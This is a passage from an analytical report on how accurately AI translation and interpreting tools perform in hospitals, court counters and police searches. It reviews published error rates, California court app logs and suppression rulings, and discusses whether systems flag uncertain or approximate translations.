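Feinberg and colleagues also used harder material than LingualAI's script. Real doctors often ramble, and one of the passages runs through a cyst behind the knee, a scan for blood clots, a possible infection, swelling and blood tests with hardly a pause. The passages averaged 78.5 words, while LingualAI's script had short, complete lines such as "Are you still doing the Budesonide irrigations?"

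LingualAI is also a specialised system. Before translating, it refines the transcript using the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary, to which clinicians can add their own terms. This step probably makes it more accurate than a general app, but could also remove an ambiguity that an interpreter would have asked about.

Finally, the scoring differed. Feinberg and colleagues counted a whole passage as clinically wrong if it contained one medically meaningful error, while Singh and colleagues averaged ratings. Nobody has run both systems on the same material, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. It seems fair to conclude that AI interpreting of short, clear remarks between English and Spanish is now close to professional accuracy, but that a hospital can infer little from this about how well AI interprets Burmese.

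Neither team scored flags. Google Translate only produced a rendering, and the interpreters had no doctor in the room, so they could not get credit for being able to ask what a speaker meant. LingualAI's developers say that in live use it monitors signs of low confidence and can bring in a certified interpreter when it detects uncertainty or ambiguous terminology. Of the features in these studies, this is the closest to an interpreter's duty to disclose, although calling for help does not by itself tell the doctor which phrase is in doubt. The trial did not test whether the feature works.

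### Earphones, glasses and recorded consultations

In *Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology*, Anisman, Pudik and colleagues (2026) staged three mock visits to a nose clinic, one of which included consent for surgery. Apple's AirPods made 2 clinically significant errors in 116 Spanish sentences and 9 in 91 Mandarin sentences. Meta's AI glasses, which did not offer Mandarin, made 7 in Spanish.

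These rates look much better than 33.3%, but they are per sentence. If errors fall at random at a rate of 10% per sentence, about four in ten five-sentence passages will contain at least one error. The visits also took place in ideal conditions, and the team timed the human interpreters but didn't score their accuracy.

Mishearing was a common cause of error. "Liver disease" became "liberty disease", and "flow" became "throat". In one severe case, a device missed "not" and reversed an instruction. Drug names gave less trouble than might be expected. Both devices handled "Eliquis" and "Tylenol" but had trouble with "labetalol". Anisman and colleagues report no warnings from either device, and they did not score warnings.

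In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026), researchers in Taiwan translated all 2,450 remarks from 20 real heart and lung consultations into Japanese. They used GPT-4o, Google Translate and UD Talk, a captioning app that relies mainly on Google's technology. Eight medical interpreters rated the translations of 40 remarks for accuracy from 0 to 5. GPT-4o had a median score of 5, while Google Translate and UD Talk each had a median of 2.

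The sample probably exaggerates the gap, since an investigator chose the remarks and left out any that all three systems had translated identically. GPT-4o also worked from typed transcripts, so speech recognition errors couldn't affect its translations. Even so, a gap this large is a reason not to treat Google Translate, the app used in so many medical studies, as representative of AI in general. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer errors.

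The Taiwanese transcripts kept the patients' half-finished sentences and ambiguous phrases, where an interpreter would ask a question. But the prompt told GPT-4o to return only the translation, which ruled out asking the patient which meaning was right. The research team decided what each remark had meant, so a lucky guess could score 5.

### Translated discharge instructions

Discharge instructions tell patients how to look after themselves once they leave hospital. Researchers can test written translation more easily than translation of live speech. In the narrative review *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) finds that the evidence on written translation is more mature.

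*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators then scored the results in 148 sections, without knowing whether a person or the AI had produced them. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

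| Language | Sections with such an error: AI | Sections: professionals | Whole documents with such an error: AI | Whole documents: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the professional translators' Chinese documents contained at least one error that could affect care, so "as good as a professional" is a lower standard than it sounds. The Spanish error rate again depends heavily on the unit counted, at 7% of sections but 24% of documents.

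The hospital had considered a large language model but preferred a conventional translation model, partly because its informatics leaders reasonably worried that a language model would invent content. However, the conventional model produces only a translation, while a language model can be told to add a note where a term has no direct equivalent. The study's human scorers could flag doubt by marking an error as "unsure of clinical impact", and two paediatricians would then decide.

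Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found better results for Chinese in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, which tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. At least 90% of sentences were accurate in both Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, according to *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, the figures fell to about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and up to 6% of the documents contained a potentially harmful error. The Chinese result differs from Seattle's 52% because the two studies used different software, defined errors differently, and scored different lengths of text, with Kong and colleagues scoring sentences and Seattle scoring sections of up to 80 words. Kong and colleagues measured only accuracy and potential for harm, so flagging an uncertain translation would not have improved a system's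 score.

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate, in the versions available in September 2024, on translating four short documents into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Hospital translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate, typically where the software had mistranslated an abbreviation or left it unexplained. They found none in ChatGPT-4's output, but four documents provide only weak evidence of safety. A chatbot could easily have asked what an abbreviation stood for, but the scoring sheet had no place to record such a question.

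Briva-Iglesias reviews other studies with similar results. In one, GPT-4o matched professional translators on children's discharge instructions in Spanish. In another, professionals who corrected AI drafts produced translations as good as or better than professional translation alone, and much faster. He concludes that the evidence favours having professionals correct AI drafts over using unreviewed AI or translating entirely by hand. The US health rule on human review already requires something similar for critical text. He also warns that researchers tend to grade the text and neglect whether patients understand it and act correctly. That criticism applies fairly to every study of discharge instructions described here.

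### What happens when an error reaches the medical record

An interpreting error that isn't corrected during the consultation can end up in the notes, where the next doctor will probably take it as fact. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens with two AI tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Three medical students played patient, clinician and interpreter in five scripted visits, and the interpreter made 20 deliberate errors. Eleven of the errors appeared in one tool's notes and 12 in the other's.

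Errors in interpreting the patient's speech were far more likely to end up in the notes. Of ten such errors, one tool recorded eight and the other recorded all ten. Of the ten errors in interpreting the clinician's speech, they recorded three and two, respectively. This would be expected if the tools relied mostly on the English speech, which consisted of the clinician's own words and the interpreter's version of the patient's. But one tool must have used some of the Spanish too, because its notes included a child's wheezing at night, which the interpreter had left out.

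The count of 11 and 12 understates the problem. In one scene the doctor prescribed two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both tools wrote "six hours", so the researchers counted this as an error that did not get through, and anyone who read the notes would think the patient had received the correct instruction. But a patient who took the tablets every four hours around the clock would take about 6 grams of paracetamol a day, against a usual maximum of 4. The interpreter also dropped the words "black stools" from a question about bleeding, and both tools recorded that the patient had denied having them, even though nobody had asked the patient about them.

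Rabotin and colleagues report no case in which either tool flagged a discrepancy, though they did not score this. The recordings contained both languages, so a tool could have compared the doctor's "six" with the interpreter's "four" and flagged the mismatch to the doctor before the patient left. The experiment tested tools from August 2025 on human interpreting errors, but an AI interpreter's mistakes could presumably enter the notes in the same way.

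### Which errors could a flag have caught?

None of these studies sorted its errors by whether a flag would have helped. The published examples allow a rough attempt.

| Original | What the software produced | Kind of problem | Would a flag have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liver disease" (Anisman and colleagues) | "Liberty disease" | Misheard | Yes, a request to repeat it |
| An instruction containing "not" (Anisman and colleagues) | The opposite instruction | Misheard | Only if the software registered that it had missed something |
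| An abbreviation (Wu and colleagues) | The abbreviation, unexplained | Unclear source | Yes, a question to the doctor |
| "Lethargy" (Martos and colleagues) | "Excessive sleeping" | Probably an approximation | Yes, a note that the original is broader |
| "Blowing your nose" (Anisman and colleagues) | "Blowing with wind" | Plain mistake | No, a correct version exists |
| A feeding tube through the nose (Martos and colleagues) | "Test tube" | Plain mistake | No |
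| "Changes in sensation" (Martos and colleagues) | "Changes in poetry" | Plain mistake | No |
| "I need to take rescue medications" (Martos and colleagues) | Nothing | Omission | No |

The last four need a better translation, and it would be wrong to tell a parent that "test tube" is an approximate rendering. A general warning of low quality might still catch some of the four, since "changes in poetry" makes no sense as something to expect after surgery. Later sections cover how well software can produce such warnings and whether doctors act on them.

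In these examples, most of the most serious errors are plain mistakes, and developers could best address them by improving the translation. Such mistakes should become rarer as models improve, but approximations will not disappear in the same way, because the other language will still lack the word.

The studies probably undercount approximations as well. Martos and colleagues cite "lethargy" translated as "excessive sleeping" as an example of an error with an unclear effect on care, and they classify such errors as not clinically impactful. Yet a parent whose baby is awake but limp and listless might not phone the doctor if the instructions mention only sleep. Back-translation can also hide a loss of meaning. A translator putting a vague Swahili phrase back into English may guess the precise original term, and the reviewer will then see a perfect match.

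Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, gives a hypothetical case of this kind. A patient uses an idiom to describe tightness in the chest, and the software translates it as "discomfort" when "pressure" would have been closer. The doctor assumes the symptom is harmless and delays further tests. A trained interpreter would have asked what the patient meant. Lopez Vera calls the problem a "confidence illusion", because AI output sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and argues that translation models are not designed to detect when they are likely to fail. That description fits most of the systems above, but not all of them, given what LingualAI's developers say it can do.

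### The case for imperfect AI

Most of these studies compare AI with professionals, but in practice the alternative is often a relative, a long wait or nobody. In North West London, where almost 700,000 people do not speak English as their main language, Imperial College London reports that hospitals do not consistently use professional interpreters when discharging patients. Families often get their instructions in English or through an informal translation that nobody has checked. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language. A written translation can take 90 minutes even in exceptional circumstances, according to Martos and colleagues, and more commonly takes days, by which time the family has left.

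Going without an interpreter also carries risks. Briva-Iglesias cites a meta-analysis in which adults who did not share a language with their clinicians had higher odds of readmission and of returning to the emergency department. Access to verified interpreting reduced the difference. Relatives are a poor substitute because, as Flores and colleagues found, untrained interpreters' errors are more often serious than those of professionals.

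AI is also cheap and quick. Singh and colleagues put the running cost of LingualAI at 3 to 4 cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video. LingualAI took an average of 9.7 seconds to translate a message. They consider this a normal pause, although many patients would find it long. The mock visits in Spanish took about a third less time with AirPods than with an interpreter in the room.

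Clinicians understandably use whatever is on their phones. Goldberg, a researcher quoted by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, says that doctors who turn to Google Translate are "trying to do the right thing", though the results are sometimes inaccurate. *Beyond translation* reports that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors. The reassurance is welcome, but it also makes patients less likely to question a fluent sentence that is wrong.

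Lopez Vera objects to making AI interpreting routine, because hospitals would then come to accept a lower standard of care for people who do not speak English, but does not dispute that AI may be better than no interpreter at all. The worry is serious, particularly when AI costs cents and a human interpreter costs dollars. But the argument is about what hospitals should buy in future, and it doesn't help a doctor who has to treat a patient now without an interpreter.

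AI tends to do worst in the languages of small immigrant and refugee communities, where interpreters are scarcest and AI is most needed. In Spanish, using software while waiting for an interpreter looks defensible for most conversations. In Somali, Martos and colleagues found errors that could affect care in 92% of sections, so a family might be safer waiting until the next morning to speak with an interpreter by phone. Their results are for one system, and a newer model might do much better, but a hospital would need to test it in Somali before relying on it.

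AI translation that works in an emergency department may still fail elsewhere in medical care, although *Lost in translation*, an *Irish Times* column (Emerson, 2026), argues that if it can work there, it can succeed in most places. Emergency departments are noisy and rushed, but many of the questions there are short and concrete, and a doctor can often check the answer by examining the patient. A psychiatric assessment may depend on what someone means by *nervios*, and a family history on which woman is *mama*, and no physical examination will reveal either.

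A system that shows which sentence to doubt would help in all these settings. A doctor without an interpreter could then rephrase the question, ask the patient to point, or postpone the one decision that depends on the answer. Buyers do not necessarily ask for this. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year and now wants software for urgent needs and quick questions about medical history, according to Echo Live's *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*. Echo Live lists the essential requirements as ease of use, good translation in a medical context and compliance with data protection law.

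## What goes wrong when AI interprets in courts and policing?

Researchers have run few experiments on AI interpreting in courts, but California has logs of real conversations, which the medical studies mostly lack. Court clerks used an app called CA Court Translator to talk with people who did not speak English. At least 32 county courts had the app at some point, at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centres, which help people without lawyers. Legal-aid groups obtained the logs through public records requests and published examples in California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter that 35 organisations backed.

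### How the app reached the counter

The app grew out of the Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020). The Council makes policy for the state's courts, and its working group tested speech recognition and translation software from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Testers recorded scripts of common counter conversations and scored the results from 0 to 5. A 3 meant that most words were right and follow-up questions could clear up the rest.

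The group graded transcription and translation separately, and sent only perfect transcripts on to the translation test. That was a sensible way to compare products, but the translation scores don't measure what happens when the software mishears someone. The group also decided not to apply courtroom standards. An earlier commission had already judged the technology too inaccurate for hearings or trials.

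It recommended a pilot focused on English and Spanish, but the app that followed offered more than 130 languages. According to slides in the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025), the app launched in July 2021 and used Google's translation engine, with a customised version for Spanish. The advocates date the launch to about 2020 and understand that the courts stopped using the app in April 2026.

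### "No contest" becomes "no competition"

In November 2023, a clerk was explaining that a traffic ticket would cost less if the driver pleaded no contest. The app transcribed the key sentence as "It's a plea offer means no contest" and translated it into Spanish as "Significa que no hay competencia" ("It means there is no competition"). The advocates print a qualified translator's version, "Es una oferta para declararse sin impugnar los cargos" ("It is an offer to plead without disputing the charges"). They do not point out that the app also dropped the words "plea offer", so nothing in its Spanish suggested a plea.

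Choosing the sporting sense of "contest" was a plain mistake, and a legal glossary would have prevented it. A flag would still have been useful after the correction, because even the qualified translator's wording leaves out the plea's consequences. An interpreter might have told the clerk, "This is the interpreter speaking. The driver may not know this kind of plea. Could you explain what it does?" An app could have shown the clerk the same request on screen, and the clerk could have explained the plea or found a Spanish leaflet.

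The advocates do not report what the driver did next. Someone who read "no competition" could hardly have known what the court was offering. The clerk had no reason to suspect a mistake, since the app had got the English more or less right.

### "Si me hace algo" and the missing subject

In September 2021 someone came to a counter about a restraining order. The clerk explained that the judge had denied the paperwork because it was on the wrong forms, and that the person would have to wait until the next day to apply again. The person replied, "Pero tendré miedo si me hace algo." The app translated this as "But I'll be scared If you do something to me."

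Spanish speakers can leave out the subject of a verb, and *hace* fits "he", "she", "it" or a polite "you". English needs a subject, so the app had to supply one and picked the clerk. The advocates' translator wrote "she/he/they".

An interpreter in doubt could have asked, "Who are you afraid of?" The app might have shown the clerk a note that the Spanish did not specify who would do the harm. It could also have avoided the problem by writing "if they do something to me", which leaves the person's identity about as open as the Spanish does.

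This example is weaker evidence of harm than the advocates suggest. The log attached to their letter shows that eleven seconds later the clerk answered that the person would have to contact law enforcement, which the advocates leave out of their account. That is a reasonable reply to somebody who fears a third party, so the clerk had probably worked out the meaning from the context and ignored the word on the screen.

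It also shows how a system could flag too much. Spanish speakers omit subjects all the time, and a clerk who saw a note on every such sentence would soon stop reading the notes. It is worth asking who the subject is when the answer matters. For example, if the person had applied for protection from both a former partner and his brother, the clerk would have needed to know which of them had made the new threat.

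### "Trámite de papeles" and the wrong case

The third conversation went wrong in two places. A person asked a clerk for the final document from a DUI (drink-driving) case, which a lawyer wanted "por trámite de papeles", roughly "for processing papers". The advocates explain that Spanish speakers commonly use the phrase for immigration paperwork, and think it more than likely meant that here.

The app's speech recogniser transcribed "DIU" where the speaker had apparently said "DUI". *DIU* is the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device, so the translation program correctly translated it as "IUD". The clerk read that the visitor had an IUD and that the lawyer wanted "an end to the paperwork due to paperwork".

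The clerk then asked, as a good interpreter would have, what paperwork the person meant and whether the case was new or old. But the same app translated both the question and the answer. The person said it was for a new case, apparently meaning the immigration one, and repeated the phrase about papers. The app wrote "I am in the process of paperwork". The clerk asked whether the person wanted copies of records and said the court had no cases for them.

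A general warning that the translation might be wrong would have added little, because the clerk already knew that something was unclear. Two specific questions might have cleared up the confusion. One was for the speaker, in Spanish: "Did you say DUI, the offence of driving after drinking?" The other was "Which papers do you need this for?"

An interpreter or an app should be careful with the second question. Adding a note that "papers" probably means immigration papers would give a court employee a guess about someone's legal status without that person's agreement. Asking the speaker which papers they mean lets them decide how much to reveal. The draft standards for American health interpreters likewise have the speaker explain an untranslatable word.

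The person's last message in the app's output ended in English with "I am legal", which might have been enough for an attentive clerk to understand. But it seems unfair to expect this of a clerk who has a queue at the window and has just read a reference to an IUD on the screen.

### What else the logs contain

The letter quotes several other failures. The raw logs behind them show that people sometimes recovered and sometimes did not.

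| What the app produced | Probable meaning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "Sting the judge to reduce a fever", put literally into Spanish | Ask the judge to reduce the fine | 18 seconds later the clerk repeated the instruction, and the app translated "ask the judge to reduce the fine" correctly |
| "I have so much money", from Punjabi | "I do not have so much money" | 34 seconds later the person's next message came out as "I have no money" |
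| "I have a diguay" | "I have a DUI" | The clerk set a date for bringing in a driving licence, and the person promised to try |
| "Honda navi" | Unknown | After 85 seconds the clerk ended the conversation with "We're done" |

The advocates call the instructions about the fine incomprehensible, but only the first attempt was. The clerk presumably saw the nonsense in the English transcript and tried again. The clerk could not have caught "no competition" from the transcript, because that error appeared only in the Spanish.

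The person was trying to explain that they could not get a licence for three months. They typed "DUI" as it sounds to a Spanish speaker, "diguay", and the app copied the unknown word into its English. Software can easily check whether a word in its output belongs to neither language, and flagging "diguay" could have prompted the clerk to ask what it meant. The clerk never learned why the person could not get a licence, and offered extra time.

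The advocates suspect that the app misidentified the language in the "Honda navi" conversation. They may be right, although the visitor's next words came out as ordinary Spanish for "why, ma'am?" The screen showed no warning that the software might be failing, and the clerk blamed the visitor, saying, "you don't make sense".

In another example, a clerk asked an Arabic speaker to write down the name, phone number and address of "the person who's getting the restraining order". The app garbled the request, so that the Arabic asked for the person who receives the order's phone number and address. The original English was also ambiguous, though the advocates do not discuss this. The person "getting" a restraining order could be the one who asked for protection or the one the judge orders to stay away. An interpreter should have asked which the clerk meant, because a form with the two people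 reversed could fail to protect anyone.

### How representative are these examples?

Legal-aid advocates chose these exchanges to persuade the Judicial Council to change its policy. The dated ones are from 2021 to 2023, and the app used an older kind of translation system. A current language model told that it was translating at a court counter would probably translate "no contest" correctly, but it would still have to choose a subject for *hace* or request clarification. Readers can identify kinds of error from the logs but not how often they occurred, because neither the advocates nor the courts have published an error rate.

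The courts' own evidence is more favorable to the app, though it comes mostly from staff. In early 2025 the National Center for State Courts, which advises court systems, surveyed the 28 courts then in the pilot. It received 15 responses from 11 courts, held focus groups with five courts and visited three. According to slides from the Judicial Council of California, staff agreed that the app worked well for short, simple exchanges and helped when no bilingual colleague was available, but that they should not use it for complicated exchanges. The official advice was to use it only when no other language service was reasonably available.

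The same slides list the app's weak points, including legal terminology, longer messages, a lot of back-and-forth and conversations about more than one issue or person. Much of what people discuss at a court counter fits that description. The visitor with the DUI began with a simple request for a document, but within two messages the conversation involved two cases and a lawyer. A clerk cannot easily predict which requests will stay simple.

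A separate staff survey, attached to the advocates' letter, shows a similar pattern. Of 18 respondents, 14 rated the app's quality and accuracy at 7 or higher, apparently out of 10. Of the two from Orange County, one gave it a 9 and the other a 3. One of the two perfect scores came from a respondent in Kings County whose office had not used the app yet. Clerks who read only English can judge whether a conversation went smoothly but can't check whether the Spanish was right.

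Four respondents ticked a box for translations that were literally correct but unhelpful in context, which is more revealing than the scores because it comes close to describing an unflagged approximation. Staff also ranked five possible features, and 12 of the 18 put a legal glossary first. None of the five was a warning about a doubtful phrase or a prompt to ask the speaker a question, so the survey could not show whether clerks wanted either. The San Benito court reported that it also kept the app for emergencies in the courtroom, although the Council had never intended it for use there.

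The Council had an expert review the Spanish messages to improve the app, but according to the advocates, nobody reviewed messages in other languages. Even the Spanish review was meant to improve later conversations, not to tell users about errors in their own. The driver who read "no competition" needed to hear about the error before deciding how to plead.

In the Judicial Council of California's *Notice and Agenda of Open Electronic Meeting* (2026), 54 courts reported fewer than ten complaints statewide about language services of any kind in 2024–25. The slides do not mention the app, and the low figure is weak evidence that it worked well, because people do not complain about mistakes they never discover.

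Some courts hardly used the translation app. Sleap (2026) reports in *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* that San Diego's civil office used it about once a month, and that its clerks preferred a telephone interpreting service. The clerks told the court that the app struggled with people who spoke quickly. This weakens the argument that imperfect AI is better than nothing, at least where a telephone interpreter is available. Other courts offered less help than either the app or a telephone interpreter. The advocates describe a self-help office in Yuba County that gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English form and told her to use Google Translate.

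The Judicial Council of California (2026) invited bids for a "next‑generation voice translator" for use across the state's courts. Sleap reports that by October 2026 the council had cancelled its plan to put AI translation at counters statewide, saying that the service first needed a review of its accuracy and efficiency.

### Consent to police searches

Police officers have used translation apps to ask drivers for permission to search their cars. In the United States, an officer without a warrant can generally search if the driver freely consents, and the prosecution has to prove that he did. A bad translation can therefore lead a court to exclude the evidence found in the search.

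The best-known case is *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* recounts that a highway patrol trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora at about 3 a.m. in September 2017. The trooper used Google Translate to ask for consent to a search, and it produced the Spanish question "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", the starting point for The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*. The search led to two charges of possessing drugs with intent to distribute.

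*Buscar* means "to look for", so the question literally means "May I look for the car?", though the driver was presumably next to it. He might have guessed what the trooper wanted, or he might equally have said yes to an armed officer without understanding the question.

In June 2018 the judge threw out the drugs evidence. Zoukis reports in *Federal Court Suppresses Evidence Where Consent to Search Vehicle Obtained Via Google* that the court found the driver had not given unequivocal consent and that relying on Google Translate to get it was unreasonable. The prosecution could not use the good-faith exception, which sometimes allows evidence from an unlawful search when the officer reasonably believed the search was lawful. *Officer’s attempt to use Google Translate to get consent to search car*, a short note on the ruling, adds that judges treat a language barrier as relevant to whether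 someone consented freely.

Other courts have been more lenient. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) compares the Kansas case with *United States v. Salas Antuna*, in which a Texas trooper asked in English whether he could look and search, and pointed to his eyes. Such a gesture can clarify an imprecise verb like *buscar*, which the court accepted as enough to convey the request. The court in *United States v. Leiva* also accepted *buscar* as enough.

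The later Ramirez-Mendoza ruling went against the police, even though Google Translate had produced a better word, *registrar*, the usual Spanish verb for a police search. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent* reports that the government offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search" and that the recording contained other translation errors. The court was not convinced that the question had been translated accurately for the driver, and his failure to protest or ask for clarification did not make the search valid.

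The court had some reason for caution beyond the missing evidence, because *registrar* also means "to register", which a traffic officer might plausibly want to discuss with a driver. An app that detected both meanings could have shown the officer the question "Do you want to look inside the car for illegal items?" and then translated that. For *buscar*, using the right verb would have been a better remedy than asking the officer to clarify.

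These rulings are a poor guide to how often such misunderstandings happen, because judges consider the translation when police find something and prosecutors bring charges. A driver who misunderstood the question but had nothing illegal in the car seldom has a reason to go to court. Still, the rulings give police a reason to want unclear translations flagged. An officer who learns at the roadside that the question was unclear can ask again or call an interpreter, but if the problem first emerges before a judge months later, the case may be lost. Court clerks have no such incentive, because a misinformed visitor usually just leaves.

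### Written translation with a reviewer

Orange County's court built its own system for translating documents, the Court Application for Translation, because commercial tools often failed on court terminology. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI-Assisted Translation in the Courts* describes it as Microsoft's translation software, further trained on the Judicial Council's legal glossaries and on real court forms and notices in Spanish and Vietnamese. Certified translators review the output.

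The training and the review deal with different problems. A glossary entry for "no contest" should stop the software from translating the plea as a reference to competition. The reviewer can then decide whether a Spanish-speaking reader also needs a note on what the plea does. If a sentence is ambiguous, the reviewer can ask the court employee who wrote it what it means. When a person at the counter said "si me hace algo" in 2021, there was no reviewer to ask what they meant.

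The advocates want the same protection for everything a machine translates in a California court, so that a qualified person approves each message before a member of the public sees it. They cite in support, among other work, a July 2026 study by Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo that compares human translations of vital government documents with translations by large language models and older neural systems. This demand is easiest to meet for documents. At a counter, where nobody has time to review each sentence, a telephone interpreter is more practical. Certified interpreters cost $1.49 to $1.99 a minute by telephone when California's court commission priced them in 2017, so a five-minute explanation of a no contest plea would have cost less than $10.

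## Do AI systems say when a translation is approximate?

A telephone interpreter who doubts that a driver will understand "no contest" can tell the clerk. Most AI interpreting systems have no way to flag such a problem. Some written translation tools prompt the user to clarify ambiguous passages. General language models can write a translator's note, and a few have done so without being told to, but developers and researchers often instruct them to return only the translation.

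### Live interpreting

*Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) compares live AI interpreting with the practice of professional interpreters. When a system has low confidence in its input, it typically produces the most probable output anyway, however much harm a mistake could do, without warning the listener that it may be wrong. An interpreter might ask for a repetition, simplify, or say that a word was hard to hear. Fantinuoli finds no such range of strategies in current systems and regards this as a safety problem in medicine and law.

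That analysis is based on how systems work, not on tests of named products. It is a little too sweeping, because LingualAI's developers say their app can bring in a certified interpreter when it detects uncertainty. But it broadly matches what other researchers and vendors describe.

*Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, lists 14 things that human interpreters aim to do. One is to signal their own uncertainty, for example with "Speaker may have said 'revenue'." Others include asking for clarification and explaining culture-specific expressions. The paper concludes that software can match interpreters only in immediacy, which mostly means speed. Current systems can do little besides switch languages and decide when to start and stop translating.

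Sperber and colleagues also describe how conference interpreters handle doubt. If a minor detail is unclear, they simplify or generalise. If the content is important, they ask the speaker or admit that they missed it. If poor sound keeps causing trouble, they warn the audience and may refuse to continue. Developers should not build systems for hospitals or courts that simplify or generalise unclear details in this way, because the listener never learns that it happened. Replacing "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" with "electrical appliances" does little harm at a conference, but a doctor who hears "painkillers" in place of two named drugs may miss important information. American court interpreters are not allowed to omit anything.

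Software can show a note on a screen while the voice continues, which is one advantage over a human interpreter. Sperber and colleagues suggest using the screen this way. They also wonder whether people would accept a machine silently correcting a speaker's slips, as they accept it from a human interpreter.

In May 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13 while keeping pace with the speaker, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Realtime translation*, describes the model as acting "as an interpreter", but in a much narrower sense than the professional codes. The model outputs translated speech and transcripts, and takes no turns of its own. The guide mentions no confidence score or marker for a doubtful phrase. It does tell developers to show users when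 the service is delayed or unavailable, so a doctor would learn that the connection had dropped but not that "liver disease" had become "liberty disease". OpenAI also recommends displaying both transcripts "when useful", which would at least let the speaker spot a misheard word.

The recommended set-up for a two-person call also provides no way to ask for clarification. One session translates the first person's speech and plays it to the second, and another session does the reverse. If a visitor to a court says "si me hace algo", the session that receives those words produces only English, and only for the clerk. A developer would have to build a separate component to ask the visitor who might do the harm.

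### Written tools that ask questions or offer alternatives

The German company DeepL launched a feature called Clarify in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). It looks for ambiguous passages in a text and prompts the user to clarify them. The prompts cover gender, idioms, numbers and dates, words with several meanings, and specialised terms. DeepL's product page, *Clarify*, lists the feature as available for translation between English and German.

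In DeepL's *How we made Clarify*, three of the people who built Clarify explain their choices. German usually specifies whether a doctor is a man or a woman, so the software prompts the user to say which is meant. It can also detect the name of a local newspaper that foreign readers won't recognise and offer to add an explanation, which is quite close to what an interpreter does with an untranslatable term. The research scientist Danielle Saunders says that developers had "side-stepped" ambiguity because they had no way of knowing what the user wanted. The team worried about delay and about overwhelming people with questions. Its first prototypes took 20 seconds to produce questions, and the released version takes about two seconds.

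A two-second delay hardly matters to someone writing a contract, but in a consultation it would add to the time needed to translate the question, hear the answer and translate that too. Clarify's questions also go to whoever is using the software. A doctor translating her own discharge instructions can say what she meant, but a doctor who pastes in a patient's letter can only guess, as the software would have done. DeepL's accounts give no figures for missed ambiguities or needless questions.

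*Get more context and understand translations more deeply* (Sheets, 2026) describes the alternative translations that Google Translate began offering in February 2026. They come with tips on when to use each and are meant especially for idioms and colloquial phrases. Users can tap "understand" for an overview of the nuances or "ask" to enter a follow-up question. The feature appeared first in the phone app in the United States and India.

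This helps people who already doubt a phrase more than those who see no reason to. The Californian clerk whose "no contest" turned into "no competition" would have had to tap "understand" on a Spanish sentence that looked normal to someone who reads only English.

### What general language models do by default

The best evidence that models add notes unprompted is two years old. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined eight language models' entries in a 2024 translation competition. Several models sometimes added comments, and in 83% of those cases the comment offered alternative translations, usually with hints about when each would fit. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this most, while GPT-4 and Aya23 hardly ever did. It happened mainly when the source text was short and lacked context, which is when an interpreter would want to ask a question.

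It is hard to tell whether newer models still flag approximations, because researchers tend to forbid it. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) instructs models translating film subtitles to work "without stopping midway or asking for clarifications". *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) uses a prompt that requires "no extra commentary", and the Taiwanese team that tested GPT-4o on hospital consultations gave a similar instruction. Such prompts make outputs easy to compare, but they prevent the studies from showing what a model would have disclosed without them. There seems to be no published count of how often the leading models of 2026 add a note or a question when interpreting for a patient or a defendant.

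Studies of ambiguous sentences offer indirect evidence. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) proposes that a translation should keep an ambiguity if the target language can do so naturally, because settling it without evidence adds information not in the source. Models often fail to do this. One item in the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) is the Latin prophecy *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris*, which means that the soldier will return and never die in war if the pause comes before *nunquam* ("never"), but that he will never return and will die in war if it comes after. Most models lost the double meaning when translating it into German. However, the benchmark consists of sentences chosen because strong systems translate them badly, so this result does not show how often models fail on ordinary speech.

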